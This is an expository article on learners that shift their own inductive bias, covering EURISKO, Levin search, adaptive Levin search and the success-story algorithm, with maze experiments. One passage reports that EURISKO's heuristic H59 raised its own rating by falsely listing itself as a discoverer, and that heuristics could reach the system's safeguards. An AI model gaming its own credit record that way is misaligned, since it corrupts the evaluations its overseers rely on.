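# Self-modifying learners that change their inductive bias using records of past success

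## What it means for a learner to change its own inductive bias

The inductive bias of a machine learning system is whatever, apart from the data, makes it prefer one solution to another. It may be a limit on the hypotheses the system can express, an order in which it tries them, or a probability distribution over the programs it might write. In most systems the designer chooses the bias and it stays fixed, but self-modifying learners change theirs while they run. Some of them record how well they do after each change and use that record to decide whether to keep the change, undo it or build on it. Work on such systems goes back to the early 1980s and now includes coding agents that rewrite their own source code.

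Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate bias with two learners that predict which blocks will stay put on a table. Both learners see a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. The first learner prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, so it concludes that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. The second uses only shape, so it concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit the data. When the learners are then shown a small blue sphere, the first predicts that it will stay and the second predicts that it will roll off. The second is right, although nothing in the two examples favoured its conclusion.

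A bias can be strong or weak, and correct or incorrect. A strong bias leaves few hypotheses to choose from, and a correct one leaves the true hypothesis among them. A bias that is both strong and correct is best, because the learner then needs only a few examples. If the bias is incorrect, the learner cannot find the true hypothesis, however many examples it sees.

In a learner that acts as well as predicts, the bias lies in the *policy*, the modifiable part of the learner that determines what it does next. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) treats every modification of the policy as a shift of inductive bias. For such learners, a *bias shift* is a lasting change to the policy. Suppose a learner writes programs by drawing instructions at random from a set of nine, all equally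 likely. Any particular program of three instructions then has a probability of 1/729. If the learner triples the probability of one instruction, a program that uses this instruction three times becomes 27 times as likely, and the learner will tend to find it much sooner. Programs that don't use the instruction become less likely, so the learner will tend to take longer to find them.

### Utgoff: enlarging the hypothesis language

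The idea of a program that shifts its own bias took shape at Rutgers University. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) placed the whole bias in the language the learner uses to describe concepts. A learner cannot consider a concept that its language cannot express, so changing the language changes the bias. If no expression in the language fits all the examples, and the teacher labelled them correctly, then the language must be too narrow and the bias must be wrong.

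Utgoff and Mitchell worked through a case from calculus by hand. The learner has to find out when an integration method applies. The method works for the integrals of cos⁵x and cos⁷x but fails for cos⁶x. The language has terms for integers and real numbers, but none that covers 5 and 7 and leaves out 6. The learner could add the term "5 or 7" or the term "any integer except 6". Both fit the examples but generalise badly, since the first wrongly excludes 9 and the second wrongly includes 8.

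A better remedy is to analyse why the method worked. The method splits off one cosine, rewrites the remaining even power in terms of the sine, and substitutes a new variable for the sine. This leaves a polynomial, which the learner can already integrate. Reasoning backwards from the polynomial through these steps shows that the exponent c must make (c − 1)/2 a whole number, so c must be odd. The learner adds "odd integer" to its language as a new term, which it can use for other concepts later.

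*Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning* (Utgoff, 1983) reported experience with an implemented model of bias adjustment. Schmidhuber and colleagues cite *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff, 1986) for the notion of a bias shift. Many of the terms that such a program proposes will be wrong. Utgoff and Mitchell noted in the 1982 paper that the program would need some way to add terms tentatively and backtrack later, and they left this problem open. Their framework could detect that the old language had failed, but it had no measure of whether a new term went on to help.

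### EURISKO: rating heuristics by past success

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a discovery program at Stanford University that worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as all its other concepts, so heuristics could examine, alter and create other heuristics. Each concept had a Worth rating from 0 to 1000. Other things being equal, EURISKO chose to run the heuristic with the higher Worth, so changing the ratings shifted the program's inductive bias.

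The ratings changed with experience. In designing fleets for the space-battle game Traveller, energy guns started with a Worth of 500. Over many simulated battles, ships with enough armour proved immune to these guns. Fleets that relied on them lost, and the guns' Worth fell to 100.

EURISKO also evaluated its heuristics by their results. It once generalised a heuristic by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed a first test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the old one. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It followed these only some of the time, kept detailed records of how they performed, and eventually retained two.

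EURISKO's fleets won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat credited the first win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he had gone through the results, removing heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarding those that seemed good. Because Lenat did part of the selection, the wins are weaker evidence for self-modification than they would be if EURISKO had selected its heuristics alone.

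The best-known episode concerns H59, a heuristic that EURISKO wrote early on. Its Worth quickly climbed to 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account, adds that the heuristic performed no useful function. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards. The eventual remedy was a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

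This was possible because EURISKO credited whichever heuristic was named in a certain field, without checking whether the discovery had depended on it, and because heuristics could write to that field. When a learner uses such ratings to choose what to run next, as EURISKO did, errors in the record become errors in its bias. Here, a useless heuristic gained priority over useful ones.

For about forty years, the evidence for these claims was mainly Lenat's own testimony. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports that the code for EURISKO and its predecessor AM turned up in a public archive after Lenat's death, and that another user has since run EURISKO with almost no changes. Others can now check the claims, though running the program does not by itself confirm the story of H59.

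### Why no bias helps everywhere

Even an accurate record describes only the past, and whether a bias shift that has helped before will help again depends on the problems to come. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, show how strong this dependence is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every learner is wrong half the time.

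For every possible history in which a learner's next prediction comes true, there is another, identical up to that point, in which it fails. Across all these histories, a learner that expects the past to continue therefore does no better than one that expects the opposite.

The theorem gives every history the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this is unjustified and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They do accept the more modest lesson that a learner going from data alone to conclusions must have a bias. Wolpert, who proved several of the original results, also denies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they are a reason to use equal weights. Wolpert's main point is that a search algorithm's performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the algorithm and the other giving the probability of each problem.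 An algorithm does well to the extent that the two lists match. Knowing that real problems are not all equally likely is not enough to identify which algorithm matches them.

Wolpert compares cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that did best on data held back from training, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, each beats the other equally often. A rule that keeps whatever has worked so far is therefore also a bias, and Gordon and desJardins say the same of any system that shifts its bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation has a justification that anti-cross-validation lacks, relative to the set of models the user supplies. This answer seems sufficient in practice, as long as the set contains something suited to the problems at hand.

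### Kolmogorov complexity and the need for related tasks

Schmidhuber and colleagues reach a similar limit for learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

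Most strings resemble the coin flips because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, so at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the strings can be shortened by k bits or more. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also uses this bound.

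Suppose two strings represent the solutions to two tasks. They share algorithmic information if access to the first allows a shorter program for the second. When the tasks are arbitrary, concatenating the solutions gives an arbitrary string, which almost certainly cannot be compressed. If the solutions shared information, the string could be compressed, because a program could list the first solution and derive part of the second from it. Arbitrary solutions therefore almost never share information, so experience with one task doesn't help with the next. Schmidhuber and colleagues add that transfer may fail even when solutions do share information, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Deriving the new solution from the old one may take longer than finding it from scratch.

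Successful transfer thus requires a sequence of related tasks. Schmidhuber and colleagues believe that such sequences are plentiful in what they call "our own highly atypical and regular universe". Goldblum and colleagues offer some support for this, having used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. They also reshaped tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and found that networks designed for vision still generalised on them. Wolpert objects that such arguments assume a distribution over problems rather than derive one. That is true, and the measurements cover only datasets that people have chosen to collect. They still make it reasonable to expect some shared structure, and theorems on learning a bias from several tasks quantify how much a learner can gain from it. The results of experiments with self-modifying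 learners therefore depend on the choice and order of the tasks, and a speed-up on one sequence is little evidence of a speed-up on an unrelated one.

### Reward rate and partial observability

A learner cannot determine in advance which bias shifts are good, so it has to measure their effects. Schmidhuber and colleagues assume an environment that occasionally provides reward, a number measuring how well the learner is doing. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t. The *reward rate* since an earlier time s is (R(t) − R(s)) / (t − s), where the elapsed time t − s includes the time the learner spends on learning.

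Including the time spent on a change can affect whether the change counts as an improvement. Suppose a learner has been collecting 10 units of reward per 1,000 steps. It spends 500 steps changing its policy and then collects 30 units in the next 1,000. Its reward rate since the start of the change is 30/1,500, or 0.02 per step, twice the old rate of 0.01. If the change had taken 4,000 steps, the rate would be 30/5,000, or 0.006, which does not yet exceed the old rate, even though the new policy is just as good.

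The learner in this setting has a single lifetime with no resets, so it cannot repeat a period without a given change and compare the results. Its only evidence about each change is the reward rate since that change was made, which also reflects any later changes. An early change therefore gets credit for helping later ones succeed, but a useless change also gets undeserved credit if it happened to come just before a good one. The success-story algorithm uses this measurement to undo changes that were not followed by a lasting rise in reward rate.

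Many of the experiments add the difficulty of *partial observability*, which means that the learner cannot tell which situation it is in from what it perceives at that moment. One maze used by Schmidhuber and colleagues has 952 free fields, but the agent can perceive only whether the way ahead is blocked and whether each of the fields to its left and right is free. Hundreds of places look the same but require different moves. Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each perceived situation, is not guaranteed to succeed here. The agent needs some form of memory, which a program can provide, for example by counting the openings on the left and turning at the third.

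### Three questions for every case

Self-modifying learners differ in what they change. Utgoff and Mitchell's framework changes only the vocabulary for stating hypotheses. EURISKO could change nearly everything, including its own control code, though Lenat reports that changes to that code always led to bugs.

Self-modifying learners also differ in the record they keep, which may be a set of labelled examples, a rating for each rule, or the total reward received by the time of each change. It matters what the record measures, over what period, and whether the learner can alter it.

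Finally, the learner needs an *acceptance rule*, a test that a self-modification must pass before the learner keeps it or builds on it. In Utgoff and Mitchell's framework, a new term has to fit the examples. In EURISKO, the ratings and Lenat's regular inspections together determined which changes stayed. A sound acceptance rule can still go wrong if the record is bad. EURISKO's preference for heuristics with a high Worth was sensible enough, but it gave H59 its priority.

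## Adaptive Levin search: making instructions that worked more likely

Adaptive Levin search (ALS) is one of the simplest learners that change their own inductive bias. For each task, it searches for a program that works. When it finds one, it makes that program's instructions more likely, so later searches try similar programs sooner. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) introduced the method in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, and Schmidhuber and colleagues gave a fuller account in 1997.

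ALS builds on Levin search, which has a fixed bias and learns nothing from one task to the next. Leonid Levin published Levin search in a 1973 paper. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *The Levin Translation* (2024), the paper was two pages long and also contained Levin's independent discovery of NP-completeness, a central idea in the study of hard search problems. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the search method too abstract and was more interested in the rest of the paper.

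### How Levin search divides its time

Levin search looks for a program by trial and error, giving each candidate run time in proportion to its probability. Each run needs a time limit because some programs never stop. Using the same limit for every program doesn't work well, because a low limit may cut off the right program and a high one wastes time on the wrong ones.

In the version Schmidhuber and colleagues used, a program is a string of instructions from a fixed list. The learner stores a table with the probability of each instruction at each position in the program. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. If there are nine equally likely instructions, a program of one instruction has a probability of 1/9, and a program of six has a probability of 1/531,441.

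The search then proceeds in phases. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Set a time budget T to a small number of steps.
2. Run each program for at most p × T steps, where p is the program's probability. Leave out programs whose allowance is less than one step. Stop if a program solves the problem.
3. If none does, double T and go back to step 2.

When T reaches 1,048,576, a one-instruction program may run for 116,508 steps, a three-instruction program for 1,438 steps, and a six-instruction program for a single step. After T doubles ten more times, the six-instruction program may run for 2,020 steps. A program stuck in an endless loop uses up its allowance, and the search moves on. Each phase repeats the work of the earlier ones, but the budgets of all the earlier phases add up to less than the current one.

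If a program with probability p solves the problem in t steps, the search will find it once T reaches about t/p. The total cost is of the same order, as Solomonoff (1979) explains in *LevinSearch79*, a set of working notes. If the probabilities of all programs add up to no more than one, the allowances in a phase add up to no more than T. Solomonoff puts the cost of the whole search at 2t/p at most. It can come closer to 4t/p if the last doubling of T overshoots, but the difference is small next to the factor 1/p.

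### Kt complexity and the optimality result

The time a search takes thus depends on both a program's probability and its running time. Levin combined the two in a measure called Kt. The Kt of a solution is the smallest value of log₂ t − log₂ p among the programs that output it, where p is the program's probability and t is its running time, including the time needed to check the solution. If each bit of a program halves its probability, then −log₂ p is the program's length in bits.

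For example, a program with a probability of 1/1,024 that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 10 + 10 = 20, and a program with a probability of 1/32 that runs for 32,768 steps has the same total, 5 + 15. Levin search reaches both at a budget of 2²⁰ steps. It takes about 2^Kt steps to find a solution, so each additional unit of Kt doubles the search time.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but Kt is computable because it takes time into account. Levin points out that the search goes through solutions in order of Kt rather than by their own length, since a short proof can be harder to find than a long one. Kt also lets us ask how hard a single problem is, such as finding a proof of Fermat's theorem.

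Levin search has the optimal order of running time for a broad class of problems. Suppose that some algorithm solves every problem of a certain type in at most f(n) steps, where n is the size of the problem. This algorithm is a program with some fixed probability p, so Levin search solves the same problems in at most a constant times f(n) steps. The constant is roughly 1/p and does not depend on n. If the best algorithm takes n² steps, the time for Levin search also grows as n², even though the search is not given that algorithm. Solutions must be quick to check because the search has to check every candidate, a requirement that Hutter (2002) emphasises in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

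### The hidden constant

The constant is the main practical obstacle. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite". Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, give the example of a 50-bit program, for which the constant is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If that program ran for one second, Levin search would need about 36 million years to find it.

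The constant is small if there are few programs to choose from. Schaul and Schmidhuber used Levin search to divide time between two solvers for logic problems. One was slow but could handle every problem. The other was often faster but relied on random choices, and it never stopped if a problem had no solution. They gave a third of the time to the slow solver, a third to the first random seed of the fast one, and the rest to further seeds. This combination was never more than three times slower than the better solver. However, it can only choose between methods that people have already written.

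Levin doubts that a general method must have an enormous constant. His reason is that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove difficult theorems, so they must contain an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He calls this just a feeling. One objection is that mathematicians have years of training and can use other people's results, so their success may owe more to experience than to a small constant at the start.

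Better search methods also have limits without additional knowledge. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies searches that learn about a candidate program only through its score, as Levin search does. In one class of problems, the program contains a hidden k-digit binary number, and every wrong guess scores zero. Any search by score needs at least (2ᵏ + 1)/2 tries on average, which is about 524,000 for 20 digits. A method that examines the data directly can work out the number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to test.

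### A large maze with a short solution

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested Levin search without adaptation, on the partially observable 39-by-38-cell maze with 952 free fields. They provided nine instructions. Eight make the agent walk forward until the way ahead is blocked, or until the field on its left or right is free, and then turn left, turn right or, in some cases, keep its direction. The ninth, Jump, sends the program to a given line a set number of times, from one to five, or indefinitely. If the agent hits a wall, the program stops, and the next program begins from the start position.

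Levin search found a program of four lines:

1. Walk forward until the field on the left is free.
2. Jump to line 1, three times.
3. Walk forward until the field on the left is free, then turn left.
4. Jump to line 1, five times.

The first two lines take the agent to the fourth opening on its left, and the third line makes it turn at the fifth. The last line repeats this, so that the agent does it six times in all. The agent reaches the goal by a shortest path, which is 127 steps long.

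Each line requires choosing one of nine instructions. Each of the two jumps also requires choosing one of four lines and one of six settings for the number of repetitions. The probability of the program is therefore (1/9)⁴ × (1/4)² × (1/6)², or about 2.65 in ten million. Levin search needed 97,395,311 steps to find it. With t = 127, the estimate t/p is about 480 million steps. The real search probably took fewer because most programs ran into a wall long before they used up their allotted steps.

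| Method | What it could perceive or remember | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | Three ambiguous percepts | 97,395,311 |
| Q-learning | Its exact position | 694,933 on average |
| Q-learning | Whether each of the four surrounding fields was blocked | No solution within a billion |
| Q-learning | Its last five instructions | No solution within a billion |
| Random search | Three ambiguous percepts | No solution within a billion |

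Q-learning was about 140 times faster than Levin search when it was given its exact position, but that information removes the main difficulty of the task. The version that remembered its last five instructions failed, even though its memory was large enough for the task. It could have learned to turn left whenever its last four instructions had all been to walk to the next opening without turning. But it had to learn separate values for 37,449 possible histories, and its bias did not favour repetitive plans.

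The Jump instruction gave Levin search such a bias by allowing loops. Without loops, the same route takes 30 instructions. Random search, which could not use Jump, had about one chance in 10²⁷ of choosing exactly those instructions in a row.

The result depends heavily on the choice of maze and instructions. The maze has a very regular solution, although it looks complicated, and a single instruction, such as "walk forward until the field on the left is free", covers a whole stretch of corridor. Schmidhuber and colleagues report similar results on many other mazes, but those mazes also had solutions that a short program could express.

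The nine instructions also do not form a universal programming language. For example, they cannot express a program that turns round in the middle of a corridor. The optimality result therefore holds only in a weaker form. According to Schaul and Schmidhuber, the search has the same order of running time as the best program its language can encode. They see this trade-off as unavoidable, because reducing the constant factor in the running time requires a more biased, less general language.

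### How ALS changes the probabilities

In the maze, the designers supplied all of the helpful bias, whereas ALS obtains some of it from experience. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) calculates how much a learner could gain this way. For an ideal solver that can check its answers, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that past data share with the new solution. Ten shared bits could make the search up to 1,024 times faster.

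ALS begins with equal probabilities and runs Levin search on the first task. If the search finds a program, ALS updates the table with a procedure called Adapt and moves on to the next task. Adapt uses a learning rate γ between 0 and 1. At each position in the successful program, it makes two changes:

- The probability P of the instruction that the program used becomes P + γ(1 − P).
- The probability P of every other instruction becomes (1 − γ)P.

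The probabilities at each position still add up to one, because the chosen instruction gains exactly what the others lose. The parameters of Jump have their own probabilities, which ALS updates in the same way. If the search fails, ALS leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

With nine instructions and a learning rate of 0.2, the probability of a chosen instruction rises from 0.111 to 0.289, a factor of 2.6. A program of four such instructions becomes about 46 (2.6⁴) times as likely. Since search time is roughly inversely proportional to a program's probability, Levin search would find this program about 46 times faster. A program that shares three of the four instructions becomes about 14 times as likely, while one that shares none of them becomes less than half as likely as before.

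This record is harder to corrupt than EURISKO's ratings, because a program gets credit only by solving the task and cannot write to the table. But the record is also very limited. ALS does not store past programs or how long each search took, and recent solutions count for more than old ones. At a learning rate of 0.2, the last three solutions account for about half of each probability. The table also treats each position separately, so if a pair of instructions was useful in lines 1 and 2, ALS does not make the same pair more likely in lines 3 and 4.

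The idea of learning probabilities for Levin search is older than ALS. In notes from 1979, Solomonoff proposed updating the probabilities of useful concepts, ideally after every problem. His later paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, proposes deriving them by compressing the whole collection of past solutions, taking into account which symbols tend to follow which.

Solomonoff gives an example of how much time this could save. If a solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and takes a millionth of a second to test, Levin search needs over 300 years to find it. Halving the length of its description raises its probability to 10⁻⁸ and cuts the search to less than two minutes. These figures are calculated, not experimental, and assume that past solutions allow such compression. Other successors to ALS store whole programs for reuse or use a neural network to supply the probabilities.

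### When a bias shift does harm

ALS changes its table after a program solves the current task, but it never tests whether the change speeds up later searches. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that a change will help with the next task, and that ALS may sometimes produce harmful bias shifts.

Making successful instructions more likely can do harm even when two tasks are closely related. Suppose a learner has nine instructions and solves the same task several times with the same four-instruction program. The next task requires a program that differs only in its last instruction. At first, practice on the old task helps, because it makes the three shared instructions more likely. But each repetition also makes the required last instruction less likely. Once the shared instructions are close to certain, more practice barely raises their probabilities but keeps lowering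 the probability of the last one.

The following table gives the probability of the new program as a multiple of its starting value, leaving aside the parameters of any jumps.

| Times the old task was solved | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.2 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 14 | 63 |
| 6 | 22 | 86 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 58 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 83 | 0.9 | less than 0.000001 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, a learner that has solved the old task ten times is worse off than one that has learned nothing. At 0.2, it takes 30 repetitions to reach this point, and at 0.05 it takes 129. A low rate is safer but helps much less after a single success.

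Schmidhuber and colleagues observed this kind of overtraining in a labyrinth with seven increasingly distant goals. The best program for the sixth goal differed from the best program for the fifth only in its last line, which had to be a jump instead of a walk followed by a right turn. After much practice on the fifth goal, the probabilities favored the old last line too strongly. A slightly more complex solution to the fifth goal, which already had a jump in that place, would have been better preparation for the sixth. ALS had no mechanism for favoring that solution, because it reinforces the first program that the search finds.

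The results depended heavily on the learning rate. The researchers tried every rate from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. When ALS kept its probabilities throughout the sequence of tasks, only low rates were workable, and 0.05 was the best. When they reset the probabilities each time the set of goals changed, the best rate was 0.32. Finding these values required running the whole sequence many times, which a learner with a single lifetime cannot do.

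Schmidhuber was more critical of ALS in 2004, calling its changes to the probabilities "rather arbitrary". Each search is still efficient relative to the current table, in that no program gets much more time than its probability warrants. But if the table has shifted in the wrong direction, the search will follow a bad bias, and a task that was easy at the start may become hard. ALS also cannot improve how it learns, because Adapt and its learning rate are outside the table it modifies.

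A later success can correct a harmful shift, but the learner has to find that success with the bias that is slowing it down. ALS alone cannot return to an earlier probability table when progress stops, so its designers combined it with the success-story algorithm, which saves the old probabilities before each change and can restore them.

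## The success-story algorithm: undoing changes that did not pay

The success-story algorithm (SSA) keeps a policy change only as long as the learner has earned reward faster since that change than before it. The changes come from other methods, such as ALS, Q-learning, a neural network or a statistical analysis, and SSA treats each of these as an action that takes time and alters the policy.

Schmidhuber's *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) described an early version that ran its check after almost every instruction. In 1996, Wiering and Schmidhuber combined the method with ALS and called the combination EIRA.

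### A stack of old policies

SSA is designed for a learner with a single life and no resets. Nowostawski's *EVM* (2009) gives the example of a mobile robot, which cannot return to the same place and situation to test a second hypothesis.

SSA therefore works from a running record kept as a stack, a list in which entries are added and removed only at the top. Some entries are pieces of the policy, which the learner copies onto the stack just before it alters them. The others are *tags*, each a pair of numbers giving the time and the total reward up to that time. SSA adds a tag at the end of every check.

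The learner acts according to its policy until a check is due. SSA then proceeds as follows:

1. If the stack has no tags, add one with the current time and total reward, and stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the reward rate since the topmost tag and the reward rate since the tag below it. If there is no tag below, use the rate since the start of the learner's life.
3. If the rate since the topmost tag is higher, keep all changes, add a new tag and stop.
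4. If it is not higher, restore the policy pieces saved above the topmost tag, remove them and the tag from the stack, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the stack has tags at times 100, 200 and 300, when the learner had collected 10, 30 and 60 units of reward. At time 400, when the next check is due, the total is 75.

| Period | Reward | Steps | Reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 300 | 15 | 100 | 0.150 |
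| Since 200 | 45 | 200 | 0.225 |
| Since 100 | 65 | 300 | 0.217 |
| Since the start | 75 | 400 | 0.188 |

The rate since 300 is lower than the rate since 200, so SSA undoes every change made after time 300 and removes the tag for that time. It then compares the rate since 200 with the rate since 100. The rate since 200 is higher, so SSA leaves the remaining changes in place and adds a tag for time 400 with a reward of 75.

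SSA undid the changes because the learner received less reward after making them (0.15 per step) than it had between times 200 and 300 (0.30 per step). It was still doing better than in its first 100 steps, when it received 0.10 per step.

The time SSA takes to run also counts when reward rates are calculated. In the 1994 version, restoring old probabilities took time, which lowered the reward rates a little further. Schmidhuber notes that this could cause SSA to undo the next set of changes as well, and in principle to empty the whole stack.

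The stack and the comparison are not part of the policy, so a policy change cannot rewrite the record the way H59 did in EURISKO. But if the reward measures the wrong thing, SSA will keep the changes that increase it.

### The success-story criterion

Let t be the time of the check, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₖ be the times of the tags that survive it, from oldest to newest. When the check ends, just before SSA adds the new tag, the following holds:

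R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

The *success-story criterion* is met when the learner has earned reward faster since the first surviving tag than over its whole life, faster still since the second, and so on up to the newest. In the example, the three rates left after the check are 0.188, 0.217 and 0.225.

The whole chain holds even though SSA compares only two tags at a time. The proof uses the fact that the rate since an older tag is a weighted average of rates over later periods. For example, the rate since 100 is the average of the rate from 100 to 200 and the rate since 200, weighted by the lengths of the two periods.

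Suppose the chain held at time s, when SSA added the newest tag, and let r be the reward rate since s. The current rate since any older tag is an average of r and that tag's rate at time s. If the newest tag passes the test, r is higher than the current rate since the tag below it. So r must also be higher than that tag's rate at time s, which was the highest in the old chain. Since r exceeds every rate in the old chain, the latest period raises all of them.

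Their order also stays the same. If A and B are neighbouring tags and A is older, the rate since A is an average of the rate from A to B, which can no longer change, and the rate since B. The chain held at time s, so the rate from A to B was lower than the rate since B. The rate since B has gone up after s, so it is still higher than the rate from A to B, and therefore higher than the rate since A.

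If the newest tag fails the test, SSA removes it. The same argument then applies to the next tag, because the chain also held when SSA added it. In the worst case, SSA removes every tag, and the criterion is true because there is nothing to compare.

The proof makes no assumptions about the environment. It doesn't require situations to recur or the learner to be able to tell which one it is in. Proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy require unlimited trials and usually assume that the current percept contains all the relevant information. But their conclusion is stronger, because meeting the success-story criterion doesn't imply that a policy is the best one.

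SSA credits an early change with the success of later ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a much later coding system, similarly credits an agent with the results of its descendants.

### Seven goals in a labyrinth

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested SSA with ALS in the labyrinth where they had observed overtraining. It measures 23 by 23 fields, and its seven goals are numbered in order of distance from the start. The learner first had to find goals 1 to 4, then 1 to 5, then 1 to 6, and finally all seven. It spent ten epochs on each set, 40 in all. In each epoch, it searched for the goals in the set one at a time, starting with the nearest.

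The reward for reaching a goal was 1 divided by the length of the path. ALS updated its probabilities each time the learner found a goal, and SSA ran a check after every search. Time was the total number of forward steps and turns across all the programs that the search tried.

The researchers ran the sequence both with and without resetting the probabilities whenever the set of goals changed. With resets, the learner could use experience only from the current set. The table below gives the number of steps, in thousands, that each learner needed to find all the goals in a set for the first time.

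| Learner | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| ALS, with resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| ALS and SSA, with resets | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| ALS, without resets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| ALS and SSA, without resets | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Learning did not help with the first set, because many short programs reach the nearest goals and Levin search soon finds one. From the second set on, ALS was much faster than Levin search, and adding SSA made it faster again. With resets, SSA sped up the learner by between 6 and 67 per cent. Without resets, the figures in the table give a range of 13 to 126 per cent. (The text of the paper puts the upper end at 26 per cent, which does not fit the drop from 192,000 steps to 85,000.)

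The totals show more clearly what SSA contributed. They are again in thousands of steps.

| Learner | First epoch of each set | Other 36 epochs | All 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, with resets | 1,600 | 70 | 1,670 |
| ALS and SSA, with resets | 984 | 66 | 1,050 |
| ALS, without resets | 980 | 840 | 1,820 |
| ALS and SSA, without resets | 671 | 202 | 873 |

ALS alone did slightly worse overall when it kept the old probabilities than when it started afresh with each set. Keeping them saved time when a set was new but lost more in the later epochs, when the learner was only repeating goals it had already found. With SSA, carrying the probabilities over from one set to the next worked better than starting afresh.

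SSA did not remove all of the harm. Even with SSA, a learner that had practised on goals 1 to 4 needed 345,000 steps for the second set, while one that started afresh needed 237,000. The learners with resets were also faster by the last epoch of each set. With SSA, they needed 6,230 steps for the four final epochs together, compared with 9,920 without resets. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute this to ballast from earlier solutions. A policy shaped by old goals can lead quickly to an acceptable program for a new goal without making the best program more likely.

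ALS accounted for most of the reduction in steps compared with Levin search. Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find the seven goals once. ALS alone completed all 40 epochs in 1.8 million steps without resets, and adding SSA roughly halved that number.

Few changes remained at the end of the runs with SSA. If each altered probability distribution counts as one change, ALS alone finished with 377 changes in the run with resets and 996 in the run without. ALS with SSA finished with 61 and 63, about 16 per cent and 6 per cent of those totals. These percentages compare separate runs, so they are only a rough guide to how many of its own changes a learner with SSA undid.

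SSA also made the learning rate less critical. ALS alone had worked only at low rates. With SSA, the best rate rose to 0.2, and the learner solved every task within 100 million steps at every rate the researchers tried. That limit is generous, since the best run needed less than a million steps. Still, a method that works even at a poor rate is valuable to a learner that cannot try them all.

All of these results come from one labyrinth, with tuned learning rates and goals in order of difficulty. The tables don't show how much the results varied between runs. The results show that SSA can help on a sequence of tasks that gets gradually harder, but not how often it would help on other sequences.

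### The change that SSA undid before goal 6

SSA helped most with the third set, when goal 6 was new. ALS had overtrained on the simplest program for goal 5, which has four lines:

1. Walk forward until the way ahead is blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump to line 1, eleven times.
3. Walk forward until the way ahead is blocked, then turn right.
4. Walk forward until the way ahead is blocked, then turn right.

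For goal 6, the last line has to be "jump to line 3, three times" instead, so the learner has to change its choices of instruction, target line, and number of jumps.

An alternative solution to goal 5 already ends with "jump to line 3, once", so only the number of jumps would have to change. But practice on the simpler program had made the jump in line 4 unlikely.

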